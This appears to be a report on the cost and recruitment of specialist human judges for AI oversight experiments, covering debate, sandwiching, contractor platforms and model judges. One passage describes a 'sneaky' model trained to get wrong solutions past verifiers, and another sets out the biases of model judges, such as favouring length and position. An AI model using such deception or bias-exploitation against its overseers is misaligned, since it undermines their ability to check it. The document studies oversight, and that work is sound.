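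Computer code is easier to check. For a set of 650 programming problems, Recchia and colleagues had two programmers judge each proposed solution. The programmers had to support their verdicts with test cases, so that anyone could check them by running the program. Only 32 problems needed a ruling from a third person, a university lecturer in computer science. Two more problems were unusable because the program's output depended on the software that ran it.

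Specialists' time can also limit the number of questions in a study. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a test of AI systems on Portuguese law, sampled 1,000 questions from a much larger set because lawyers' time is expensive. Between them, 22 lawyers took on 24 blocks of 50 questions, enough to cover the whole sample once. But seven blocks went to two lawyers, three apparently went to nobody, and one lawyer stopped after 33 questions. The 1,183 answers therefore cover only 833 questions, and a sixth of the sample has no human answer. It might have been better to assign every block once before assigning any a second time, unless the study needed two opinions on some questions to measure agreement.

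Long reports can take much more time to check. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD students spent more than 400 hours checking the factual claims in long reports that AI systems had written on the students' own research questions. At an average of about $30 an hour, the work cost at least $12,000. In a pilot, more senior academics were often less attentive to fine details. The students had to have published as first authors and reviewed papers in their field. Their payment depended on passing a hidden test, in which the researchers compared some of their verdicts with known answers.

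### A hundred hours from each researcher

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* required much more of its participants, and more than a third did not finish. Chenglei Si and two colleagues at Stanford University tested whether research ideas written by a language model hold up as well as human ideas once someone carries them out. They gave each participant one idea about language models, without saying whether a person or a model had written it, and three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. Other researchers reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

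The team advertised on social media and at conferences and approached suitable people directly. It checked candidates' publication records and interviewed them about their commitment. To match people to work they understood, it asked which of seven topics they preferred and randomly assigned each person an idea from those topics. Participants still rated their familiarity with their topic at only about three on a five-point scale, so someone with a strong record in a field may know little about a particular question in it.

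Of the 66 people who joined, 43 finished. One stopped because the assigned idea was too vague to carry out, and the other 22 left for personal reasons. If these explanations are complete, the departures probably did little to distort the comparison between human and AI ideas. But people who have lost faith in a project may be quicker to leave it for personal reasons, so the quality of the ideas could have influenced more of the departures.

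Participants earned $20 an hour, plus $600 for finishing, and the team reimbursed their computing costs. They worked an average of 103 hours, so each earned about $2,660, or $26 an hour. Pay for the 43 finished projects came to about $114,000. Although the completion bonus made up nearly a quarter of that pay, 35% of participants left before finishing. If each of the 23 people who left had worked 25 hours at $20 an hour, their pay would have added $11,500.

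The reviewers' job was closest to that of a judge in an oversight experiment. The team recruited 58 reviewers and paid them $50 for each of 181 reviews. Reviews took 52.5 minutes on average, so reviewers earned about $57 an hour. Each review cost roughly six to eight times as much in wages as a judgment in Khan's debate study. All the reviews cost $9,050, or about 7% of the total pay, because producing the work took much longer than assessing it.

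Extra reviews could not make up for the small number of projects. When the researchers counted each of the 181 reviews as a separate observation, human ideas scored significantly higher than AI ideas for excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and when the researchers averaged them to get one score for each of the 43 projects, none of the differences was significant.

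The study got a clearer result by comparing each idea's score after execution with the score an earlier group of experts had given it beforehand. The overall score fell by 2.0 points on a ten-point scale for the AI ideas and by 0.6 for the human ideas, a significant difference (*p* = 0.004). Ideas vary greatly in quality, and measuring the change in each one removes much of this variation. A team that can afford only a few specialist judges could similarly record each judge's belief before and after a debate.

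In six of the 24 AI-written ideas, the original plan was for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to rate a model's output. The participants used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One reviewer complained that without human ratings it was hard to tell whether the output had improved.

### Developers who do not want to work without AI

An oversight experiment usually has to measure how well people do without the AI system's help. Specialists who use AI every day may refuse to take part in this half of the study. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems' abilities, ran into this problem in two trials with professional software developers.

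*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, in which 16 open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed the tasks in advance and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

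METR looked for participants among its professional contacts, on Reddit forums for programmers, and on GitHub. It searched the 250 most popular GitHub projects and others related to AI for people who had contributed at least five changes in the previous three months. Fifty-one developers expressed interest in a survey. The team chose about 20 who knew their project well and had the time, but several dropped out early for reasons unrelated to the study.

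The developers earned $150 an hour. Tasks took two hours on average, so pay for the 246 tasks came to about $74,000. Each developer also spent up to five hours on calls, training, interviews and listing tasks, which could have added another $12,000. Becker and colleagues paid no bonus for finishing a task, because one might have encouraged developers to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards.

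Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, but the mistaken belief matters for oversight studies more generally, because specialists' opinions on whether an AI system helped them are a poor substitute for measuring their work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and cut the pay to $50 an hour. They contributed more than 800 tasks. If these also took two hours on average, the pay came to about $80,000, so METR collected more than three times as many tasks as in the first trial for roughly the same money. But METR (2026) concluded that the results did not reliably measure the effect of AI.

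A growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Those who joined chose their tasks more selectively, and between 30% and 50% said in surveys that they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Some were also less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

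In a hypothetical trial, a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, or 30% overall. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial because they would be the most painful to do without AI, the trial measures a saving of only 10%, however large the sample.

METR estimated that AI saved the returning developers 18% of their time and the new ones 4%. Both 95% intervals include the possibility that AI made developers slower. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the study is missing the developers and tasks that people expected AI to help most.

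The lower pay probably contributed to the problem, but METR considers developers' rising expectations of AI the main cause. Higher pay had not entirely prevented it in the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Because both the tools and the pay changed between the trials, comparing the two cannot separate their effects. METR could measure the effect of pay by randomly assigning developers different rates within one trial.

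METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay. It could also set the tasks itself, so that developers can't withhold any. Assigning each developer to work with or without AI throughout the study is another option. This would remove the incentive to choose tasks selectively, but more people would probably refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

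In most judging experiments, the researchers choose the questions and answering one without AI takes minutes, so a specialist gives up much less than a developer who has to do 15 hours of ordinary work without AI. Specialists are more likely to refuse to work without AI in long experiments, such as those that require them to write the arguments or research each question for half an hour. Researchers should record how many people decline for this reason, since those people may be the most experienced users of AI.

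### Recruitment channels and rewards other than pay

Many of these teams found their specialists through people they already knew. For the legal chatbot study, researchers used their own networks and a law school directory. For *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), researchers personally approached 48 editors and editorial board members of leading management journals and asked them to judge research proposals. They also recruited junior scholars through professional networks, including indirect contacts. They excluded junior scholars who spent less than a minute on each proposal, but trusted the editors enough to skip this check.

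Recruiting specialists through personal contacts costs little and makes it easier to judge their qualifications. But specialists who know the researchers may share their views or want the project to succeed, and a group without the right contacts will struggle to repeat the study. This method also limits the sample size, because researchers can ask their contacts for only so many favours.

Cold email reaches strangers but takes longer. The AI-reviewer study contacted scientists this way and told them how much time the work would take. Each interested scientist received a list of ten papers and picked the ones they felt qualified to assess. They then had at least a month for the work, which took about three hours per paper. Recruiting the 45 scientists took from September 2025 to April 2026, and they worked 469 hours in total. At $50 an hour, this would cost about $23,000, much less than a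 year of the researchers' own time. Time may therefore limit a university team that wants specialist judges more than money does.

The table compares hourly pay in these studies. It also includes *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), in which 12 doctoral-level social scientists tried a tool that simulates human participants.

| Study | Specialists | Cash pay | Approximate hourly rate | Other benefit |
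|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 software developers | $150 an hour | $150 | Paid to work on their own projects |
| *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, reviewers | 58 AI researchers | $50 a review | $57 | |
| METR, second trial | 57 software developers | $50 an hour | $50 | Paid to work on their own projects |
| *MedFabric* | 3 people with biomedical training | $50 an hour | $50 | |
| *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* | 12 social scientists | $40 for about 70 minutes | $34 | Tried the tool on a study from their own field |
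| *DeepFact* | PhD students | About $30 an hour | $30 | Reports on their own research questions |
| *KoBLEX* | Legal experts | $75 for about 2.5 hours | $30 | |
| *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, participants | 43 AI researchers | $20 an hour plus $600 | $26 | Ownership of the finished project |

Pay has little to do with the difficulty of the work. The researchers who spent a hundred hours on a project earned the least per hour, less than half as much as the people who reviewed the results in under an hour. They accepted this partly because they could keep the projects, and a publishable paper can be worth more to an academic than a few thousand dollars. The Stanford team let them develop the work further and publish it if they disclosed whether the idea came from a person or an AI system, and several took up the offer.

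Contributors to *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a collection of exam questions in many languages, chose explicitly between money and co-authorship. The payment was

*P* = *N* × (*r* + *b*) × *m*

where *N* is the number of questions, *r* is a rate that rises from $0.50 to $0.70 a question with the size of the contribution, *b* is a bonus of 5 cents for exam papers that were laborious to convert into text, and *m* is 1.05 or 1.10, depending on how many subjects the questions covered. Someone who delivered 1,000 laborious questions in three subjects earned 1,000 × ($0.65 + $0.05) × 1.10 = $770. A contributor who chose co-authorship for the same work gave up that sum. Collecting existing exam questions does not require a specialist, but the choice gives a rough price for an author's credit.

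The junior scholars who judged research proposals received 100 yuan (about $14), access to a research tool the team had built, or both. Small rewards like these suit short tasks but are less likely to keep someone working for weeks, and a tool attracts only people who have a use for it.

Rewards tied to the research can also bias it. Co-authorship suits people who write questions or check reference answers, because other specialists can verify their work. But a judge who will be named as an author has a stake in the result and probably knows what the researchers hope to find. Ownership causes less trouble when independent reviewers assess what a participant produces, as in the Stanford study. Judges in a debate experiment produce only verdicts, which they cannot develop into papers of their own, so recruiters have less to offer them besides money.

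## The contractor pools behind frontier laboratories

Frontier laboratories, which build the most capable AI models, attract specialists mainly with money. They usually hire annotation contractors, who write, grade or check data for AI developers, through intermediary companies. One of these companies, Surge AI, staffed the 2022 sandwiching study. Another is Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. Mercor switched to training data after many AI developers asked it to find professionals. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

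### From application to first payment

Mercor recruits experts before it knows what work it will have for them. To apply to its standing *Biotechnology Expert* listing, a scientist spends about 20 minutes submitting a CV and completing an interview with an AI system. Mercor then checks the scientist's background, adds them to a pool and invites them to apply when a suitable project starts, anywhere from a week to several months later.

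According to Contrary Research, an investment research firm, candidates can retake the interview up to three times, and a pass counts towards later roles, so a physician who has passed an assessment of diagnostic reasoning doesn't have to repeat it for the next project. This spreads the screening hours *S* in the cost formula over many projects and clients, whereas Khan's team paid to test 30 recruits for a single study.

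Contractors also recruit one another. In January 2026, Katherine Bindley reported in the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, that a bonus of $250 per recruit had contributed to a flood of LinkedIn posts and suspicions of a scam. Mercor now pays 20% of the recruit's earnings, up to four times the recruit's hourly rate, so the maximum for a recruit earning $110 an hour is $440.

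In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a content marketer who goes by Katya describes working for Mercor. A few weeks after her interview, the company sent an offer that required her to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each and a list of criteria for judging answers. Managers, who referred to the customer only as "the client", paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. With its next offer, Mercor asked her to join an induction call 45 minutes after signing, on a Sunday evening.

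Her experience was abrupt, but short projects are normal. According to Built In, a technology jobs site, most Mercor projects take 10 to 30 hours a week for three or four weeks. That is long enough for a trial like Khan's main test, but the New York University study needed some judges to stay for months.

Applicants have little power to change the contract. Laura Kittel, an academic, told Bindley that she read hers as giving an unnamed client royalty-free rights to her past and future papers. Mercor's AI assistant emailed her that she could not amend it. Mercor says the terms cover only material that a contractor chooses to use in a project. Academics who plan to reuse their own unpublished questions would still have reason to read the terms closely.

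Mercor's contractors must run Insightful, a program that records their hours and may take periodic screenshots. They can start its timer only after Mercor has assigned them a project, which may take up to a day to appear. Mercor pays weekly, but the payment company Stripe holds the first payment for seven days. Alignerr, a rival owned by the data company Labelbox, also tracks hours and captures screenshots on some projects, according to its *Log time for external projects*.

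This monitoring addresses the problem of judges secretly using AI, which Recchia and colleagues had to solve for themselves. A Mercor spokeswoman told Bindley that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. Screenshots would reveal a chatbot on the monitored computer but not one on a phone, so they discourage cheating but can't rule it out.

Mercor treats project materials, client information and prompts as confidential, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes the non-disclosure agreements as hefty. A contractor who later judges a university's debates may therefore not be allowed to say which model they helped train or what they trained it on.

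### What the specialists produce

Most of this labour goes into training data and evaluations. In Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*, companies in the business say they sell prompts with ideal answers, rubrics for grading a model's responses, and corrections to its current output. Mercor's *Healthcare & Clinical Experts* describes similar work for doctors, who compare a model's recommendations with current standards of care and write realistic patient cases to test it.

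Rubrics became valuable because developers have no automatic test for a legal memo or a financial analysis, as they do for whether code runs. A rubric breaks a good answer into criteria that a grader, often another model, can check one at a time. Mercor also uses expert-written tasks and rubrics in its own benchmark, the AI Productivity Index, which covers medicine, law, consulting and investment banking, according to Fortune (2026).

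The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering PhD-level questions, such as how to test thousands of genetic variants linked to heart disease on a budget of under $50,000. Each question took about two hours, so an answer cost about $200 in pay. OpenAI used the answers to help its models handle similar questions from customers.

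That is roughly four times the estimated $48 that Recchia and colleagues' clinicians would have cost per medical question. But nobody is measuring how often the specialists are wrong or whether a model's help makes them more accurate, so the work is not an oversight experiment. To run one, a laboratory would need to give the same specialists questions with known answers and assign some of them to work without help. It could make a later oversight study cheaper by reusing the specialists' answers and rubrics as reference answers.

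### Where the 2026 figures come from

Most published figures about Mercor come from the company or its chief executive, Brendan Foody, even when a newspaper prints them. Figures for average pay in 2026 range from $86 to about $125 an hour. Fortune found the $86 figure on Mercor's website in January. A Financial Times profile put the average at $95, according to its headline in the newsletter Ben's Bites.

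Higher figures appeared in the second half of the year. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, attributed an average of about $105 to Mercor in an article that also drew on New York Times reporting. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, found $111 on Mercor's page for experts and reported that Foody told Fast Company the average was around $125. In November, Mercor's home page listed $90 as its "average contracted rate".

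Even if pay rose during the year, that would not explain why a figure of $90 followed one of $125, so the numbers probably average different things. Suppose nine contractors work 20 hours each at $60 an hour, and a specialist works five hours at $350. The average rate is $89 an hour across contracts but $68 across hours worked. A few expensive specialists can raise the average across contracts well above what most of the hours cost. None of the sources explains which calculation Mercor uses.

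Mercor's reported daily payouts can be checked against its revenue. The company said it paid contractors more than $1.5 million a day in late 2025, about $2 million in January 2026 and $4 million by July. At $4 million a day, it would pay $1.46 billion a year. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June, so contractors would receive about 73% of it. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates their share at 60% to 70%, which is close enough to make the payout figure plausible.

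Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what a laboratory pays. At that share, each $100 of contractor pay would cost the laboratory $143 to $167. The platform fee *f* would be 43% to 67% of pay, compared with the 33.3% that Prolific charges universities.

Reports on the size of Mercor's network use the figure of 30,000 in at least two ways. Bindley reported that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, whereas a feature that qk123 reposted put the number working each week at around 30,000. Foody told Fast Company that the whole network numbered over 100,000, which matches Sacra's estimate of everyone Mercor has hired. Mercor claims more than five million experts on its website, most of whom must never have worked for it.

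At $105 an hour, $4 million a day pays for about 267,000 hours a week. That is about nine hours each for 30,000 people, or less than three hours each for 100,000. Since most projects take at least ten hours a week, 30,000 is the better estimate of how many people work in a given week. But that figure has not changed since late 2025, while payouts have more than doubled, so it may be out of date.

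Foody also told Fast Company that demand from AI laboratories is three to four times what Mercor can supply. Only Mercor can see its unfilled orders, and its chief executive has an interest in reporting high demand. The claim also seems inconsistent with the months that people in the pool may wait for a project. Both can be true if laboratories want a few rare specialists at short notice while many other applicants have no work. Osvald Nitski, a product manager at Mercor, told Fast Company that some projects have such high requirements that the company looks for particular people by name.

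### Advertised and received pay

The best-known rates come from advertisements, and the highest apply to very few people. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports the highest attorney rate in the table. The amounts are in dollars per hour, and several come from news reports about the advertisements.

| Specialists | Advertised rate | Company | Reported by |
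|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital partners | Up to $1,000 | Surge AI | Al Bayan |
| Investment bankers and management consultants | $300 to $500 | Surge AI | Al Bayan |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | Not named | PYMNTS |
| Psychiatrists | Up to $350 | Mercor | Al Bayan |
| Chemists with doctorates | Up to $200 | Alignerr | Al Bayan |
| Internists and cardiologists | $130 to $180 | Mercor | Mercor |
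| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | Not named | PYMNTS |
| Lawyers | $60 to $150 | Mercor | Dagens PS |
| Biotechnology scientists | $110 to $125 | Mercor | Mercor |
| Software engineers | $70 to $110 | Mercor | Mercor |
| Biologists and social scientists with PhDs | $60 to $70 | Mercor | Mercor |

There is less evidence on what people are actually paid. On Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation*, a page where physicians report their pay for AI work, 23 responses gave a median of $170 an hour and a range of $100 to $420. The median is near the top of Mercor's range for internists, so Mercor's advertisements for doctors look broadly accurate. But one psychiatrist reported $150 from Mercor, less than half of the $350 advertised for psychiatrists. Physicians with a complaint or an unusually good rate may also be more likely to respond.

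Generalists earn much less. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average across the market at $31 an hour, based on salary data from job sites. Dagens PS reports that one company promised Swedish-speaking data labellers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn said they received as little as €3.

Unpaid time lowers the real rate further. According to Mercor's guide, onboarding and assessments on a typical platform take two to three hours. If a contractor spends three unpaid hours on them and then works ten hours at $100 before the client cancels the project, the real rate is $77 an hour. Dagens PS also repeats a worker's complaint that a company closed their account over alleged cheating, which the worker denies, and left $3,000 of work unpaid. Individual complaints do not show how common this is, but paying promptly for every test could help researchers appeal to experienced contractors.

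### What laboratories have learned from their own contractors

OpenAI published two studies in 2024 that used contractors to test ways of making oversight easier. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a language model to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. Other contractors then assessed reviews written by the model and by paid human reviewers.

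Inserting bugs provides reference answers cheaply, because the person who hides a bug knows where it is. But a deliberate bug may not resemble the mistakes a model makes, so the researchers also used code with naturally occurring errors. On that code, contractors preferred the model's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. Models also caught more bugs than human reviewers. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

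A preference is weaker evidence than a correct verdict, because a contractor who cannot find a bug alone may also struggle to tell a real criticism from a convincing invented one. The bug counts are more informative for oversight, and they suggest that people helped mainly by removing the model's false alarms.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied whether people could follow a model's solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. They found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

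The researchers then trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could verify, while a "sneaky" version tried to get wrong solutions past it. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The time limit put the judges at a disadvantage to the model even though the subject was not difficult, much as hiding a story from the judge does in a debate, so OpenAI did not need specialists. But each stage of training produced new solutions for people to judge, and collecting these judgments is easier for a team that can call on the same contractors repeatedly than for one that recruits from scratch.

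For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of how well models answer health questions, Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI recruited 262 physicians, mainly to write rubrics for 5,000 conversations. Some physicians also wrote their own answers, either without a model or after reading a model's answers. Comparing these answers with the models' own resembles sandwiching, with experts in place of novices. Physicians improved on the answers of models from around September 2024, but on average could not improve on those of models from April 2025.

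A language model scored the answers against the physicians' rubrics, so a doctor's good advice could lose marks if it was brief or fell outside the criteria. Even so, the result matches what Recchia and colleagues found with freelancers, who did no better than the model they were checking. It also means that paying a specialist's wage no longer guarantees a judge who can correct the model.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check the factual accuracy of a model's statements. People were more accurate with an AI assistant, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI rater's confidence worked better than using either alone. This suggests that having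 people rate only the cases where the AI is unsure could save money, though this would fail wherever the AI is confidently wrong.

### How much a standing pool helps

Laboratories can find specialists faster than universities can. Matt Fitzpatrick, who runs the training company Invisible Technologies, told Fast Company that clients may want 50 experts in a field like computational biology overnight and usable data within a week. By comparison, Khan's team waited almost a month for its judges, and recruiting scientists for the study of AI reviewers took about seven months.

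Fitzpatrick was describing his own company's service, and his specialists produce training data rather than judgments. A debate study also has to train and test its judges, which would account for most of the wages in the shortened version of Khan's trial. Hiring from a standing pool avoids the search for candidates but only part of this preparation. Contractors who grade models for a living may learn faster, but they may also be more suspicious than the overseers researchers want to study.

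Laboratories could easily afford the wages. That trial cost at most $22,400, which Mercor pays out in about eight minutes. Yet the 2022 sandwiching study, run mostly from Anthropic, had only ten participants. OpenAI assembled a group of 262 physicians, but primarily to build a benchmark.

Oversight researchers inside a laboratory may have to compete with training teams for budget, and laboratories may run larger experiments they never publish. Either way, the published results give university groups little reason to think laboratories have already settled the questions.

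### What the market does to university groups

University researchers increasingly compete with frontier laboratories to hire the same people. In its guide to pay, Mercor recommends expert work to PhD students and postdocs who want extra income while they finish their studies or look for permanent jobs. Its rival Handshake AI connects students and graduates with technical training projects. Even on Prolific, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS.

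The PhD students who checked reports for *DeepFact* earned about $30 an hour, half the minimum that Mercor advertised for biologists with PhDs in January 2026. Before fees, hiring 20 biologists for ten hours each would cost $6,000 at the *DeepFact* rate, $13,000 at $65 an hour and $23,500 at the middle of Mercor's biotechnology range. The difference between the lowest and highest totals is about ten weeks of a $90,000 research salary, so a university that can pay for a researcher can probably pay for a small expert study, but not for many.

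METR paid the developers in its second trial $50 an hour, while Mercor was advertising $70 to $110 for software engineers. Developers who accept a rate so far below the market may not be typical of the profession, since those with better offers may be the most skilled or the most used to working with AI.

Competition for experts is uneven, however. If Mercor really has five million registered experts and 30,000 of them work in a given week, fewer than 1% are active that week. The supply of qualified people may also be growing. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people doing this work include recent graduates with advanced degrees who face a brutal job market. University groups are therefore more likely to struggle to hire a cardiologist than a biologist with a recent doctorate.

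Researchers can also offer things that contractors often lack, such as a named employer, a clear purpose and a date when the work will end. Katya had been counting on her first project to pay the deposit on a flat. A study that guarantees ten hours of work may appeal to someone in her position even at a lower rate, though the researchers may then have to pay for judgments they don't need.

Groups that hire from this market should ask recruits whether they have recently graded or trained language models. People with that experience may be better at spotting a false argument than the professionals who would supervise AI in a hospital or law firm. Confidentiality agreements may prevent them from giving details, but a yes or no would let researchers compare judges with and without that experience.

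Specialists' questions also go out of date quickly. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge, writes problems he believes no model will solve for two years, but Dagens PS reports that he has seen the latest version of ChatGPT answer in half an hour. If a group takes seven months to recruit its judges, models may be able to answer its questions before the experiment begins.

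## Studies that replace the judges with language models

Researchers can avoid recruiting human judges by using a language model as the judge. A strong model argues, and a weaker model reads the question, the two answers and the transcript, then chooses one of the answers. The gap in ability between the two models represents the gap between a future AI system and its human overseers.

A model judge also retains nothing between sessions, so it can judge many questions about the same story. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the test set had 47 questions for the human judges and 400 for the model judges.

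### Nine tasks and five million calls

Kenton's team at Google DeepMind replaced human judges with language models "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed". Its 2024 experiments covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks hid a text from the judge, as earlier debate studies had done. Five hid nothing and tested knowledge or reasoning, with questions from school mathematics to graduate-level science. One paired questions with images.

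Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small open model. Researchers who recruit people can't easily vary a judge's ability in steps like this.

The experiments took about five million model calls (requests for text), many of which produced arguments rather than verdicts. For each speech in the main debates, the debater wrote four drafts and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive, so a three-round debate needed about 30 calls before any judge read it.

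Debate beat consultancy on every task. Kenton's team considers this a low bar, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers the question alone is harder for debate to beat. On the hidden-text tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than without one, but all of them did better still when they could read the text.

On the five tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, were less accurate with a debate than without one. GPT-3.5 improved (*p* = 0.037), and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant. Since four judges were tested, the one modest improvement could easily be due to chance.

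The team also examined what happens when the strong model argues for the answer it believes, as it might in real use. Judges who heard only a consultant were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. Judges caught the model's mistakes much more often when a second debater opposed it, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. Average accuracy can hide this difference. On the hidden-text tasks, the strong model chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would also score 88%.

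Using models as judges made it cheap to vary the debate protocol. Neither cutting the debates from three rounds to one nor showing the judge worked examples made a significant difference. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering tended to lower their accuracy or leave it unchanged.

### The price of a model judgment

Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 model decisions and 507 human ones. They do not state what the model decisions cost, but they paid for some of them with credits from a prize. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, so the cost can be roughly estimated. The debates were at most 600 words long, so a model judge might read 1,500 tokens, including instructions, and write 500. At an assumed $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, each decision would cost 1.2 cents and 75,000 would cost $900.

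The detective-story study of 2026 paid at least $6.50 per usable human judgment. At that price, 75,000 judgments would cost about $490,000. Group discussions between models use more tokens, but even if the models cost ten times the $900 estimate, human judges would cost more than 50 times as much.

Using language models as judges makes each judgment cheaper but does not increase the number of questions. All the decisions concern 100 pairs of statements, which the researchers wrote without having specialists check them. In the cost formula, judging hours fall to almost zero, so reference answers and staff time make up most of the bill.

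Collecting more verdicts from the same judge also soon stops helping. Khan's team took the majority of three verdicts from a GPT-4-Turbo judge, which raised its accuracy by four points, but further votes added nothing. Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven models were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they add less information than the same number of different people.

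### Whether models respond to debate as people do

In Khan's study, model judges were right 48% of the time without a transcript, 54% after a consultancy and 76% after a debate. Human judges in the same conditions were right 60%, 78% and 88% of the time. A team using only model judges would have ranked the conditions in the same order, but would have overestimated debate's advantage over consultancy, at 22 percentage points instead of 10.

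Carro and colleagues hid no text from the judges, and their results with models often differed from their results with people even on whether debate helps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after a debate for people and for eight models. It shows the models first without any instructions about what to believe, then with an assigned belief that was true in half the runs and false in the other half.

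| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Before, with assigned belief | After, with assigned belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41 | 58 | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 90 | 52 | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 96 | 53 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 91 | 50 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 85 | 54 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 79 | 52 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 63 | 53 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68 | 59 | 63 | 44 |
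| Gemma 3 4B | 72 | 48 | 44 | 40 |

Without assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma got significantly worse. The comparison with people is unfair, because the models could already answer most of the questions and so had little to learn from debate. All five commercial models still finished well ahead of the human judges.

Assigning beliefs removed this head start. GPT-4o then gained seven points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten, both significant, while the other models barely changed or got worse. People gained 16 points, with a rough 95% interval of seven to 26, so GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have benefited about as much as people did.

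However, assigned beliefs are a poor imitation of real ones. People who started with a false general belief rose from 20% to 44% after a debate, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% when told to hold one. Carro and colleagues note that they told the judge to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. Some models may have given more weight to the first instruction.

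With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate did not beat consultancy under either set of instructions, contrary to what Khan's and Kenton's teams found. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, as when a story is hidden from the judge. They also cite a 2026 paper by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. Researchers can check this cheaply by putting the questions to the debater and judge models before running any debates.

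### Biases in model judges

Khan's team found four biases in its model judges. The judges favoured longer arguments, even when those arguments were weaker. They favoured answers in a particular position, so swapping the order could change the verdict. They were overconfident, whereas the human judges were underconfident in debates. They also sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

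A debater that revised its arguments after criticism won more often, but its speeches also became longer. Because the judges preferred longer speeches, the researchers could not tell whether the arguments had improved. They therefore set a target of 100 words and rejected any speech shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

The order of the arguments can affect a model judge's verdict more than their content. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. It was often just choosing the first argument, which its average accuracy of 63% doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

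Khan's team judged every debate twice, with the order swapped, which doubles the number of verdicts. Kenton's team found that randomising the order gives the same result on average, with slightly more noise. Both methods stop position bias from favouring one side, but neither makes the judge read more carefully. Khan's team found that GPT-4-Turbo's position bias was about the same size as that of human judges.

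Carro and colleagues found that human judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all human judges, so discarding less confident verdicts would improve accuracy. Model judges assigned a false belief tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so the same filter would tend to keep their wrong verdicts.

### The arguments for and against substitution

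One reason to use model judges is that researchers can test more. Khan's team compared 20 versions of its debaters by calculating 80 win rates on 291 questions, which implies about 23,000 judgments. Human judges cost $6 or more in wages per judgment, so using them for this comparison would have cost about $140,000, several times what the project paid its human judges in total.

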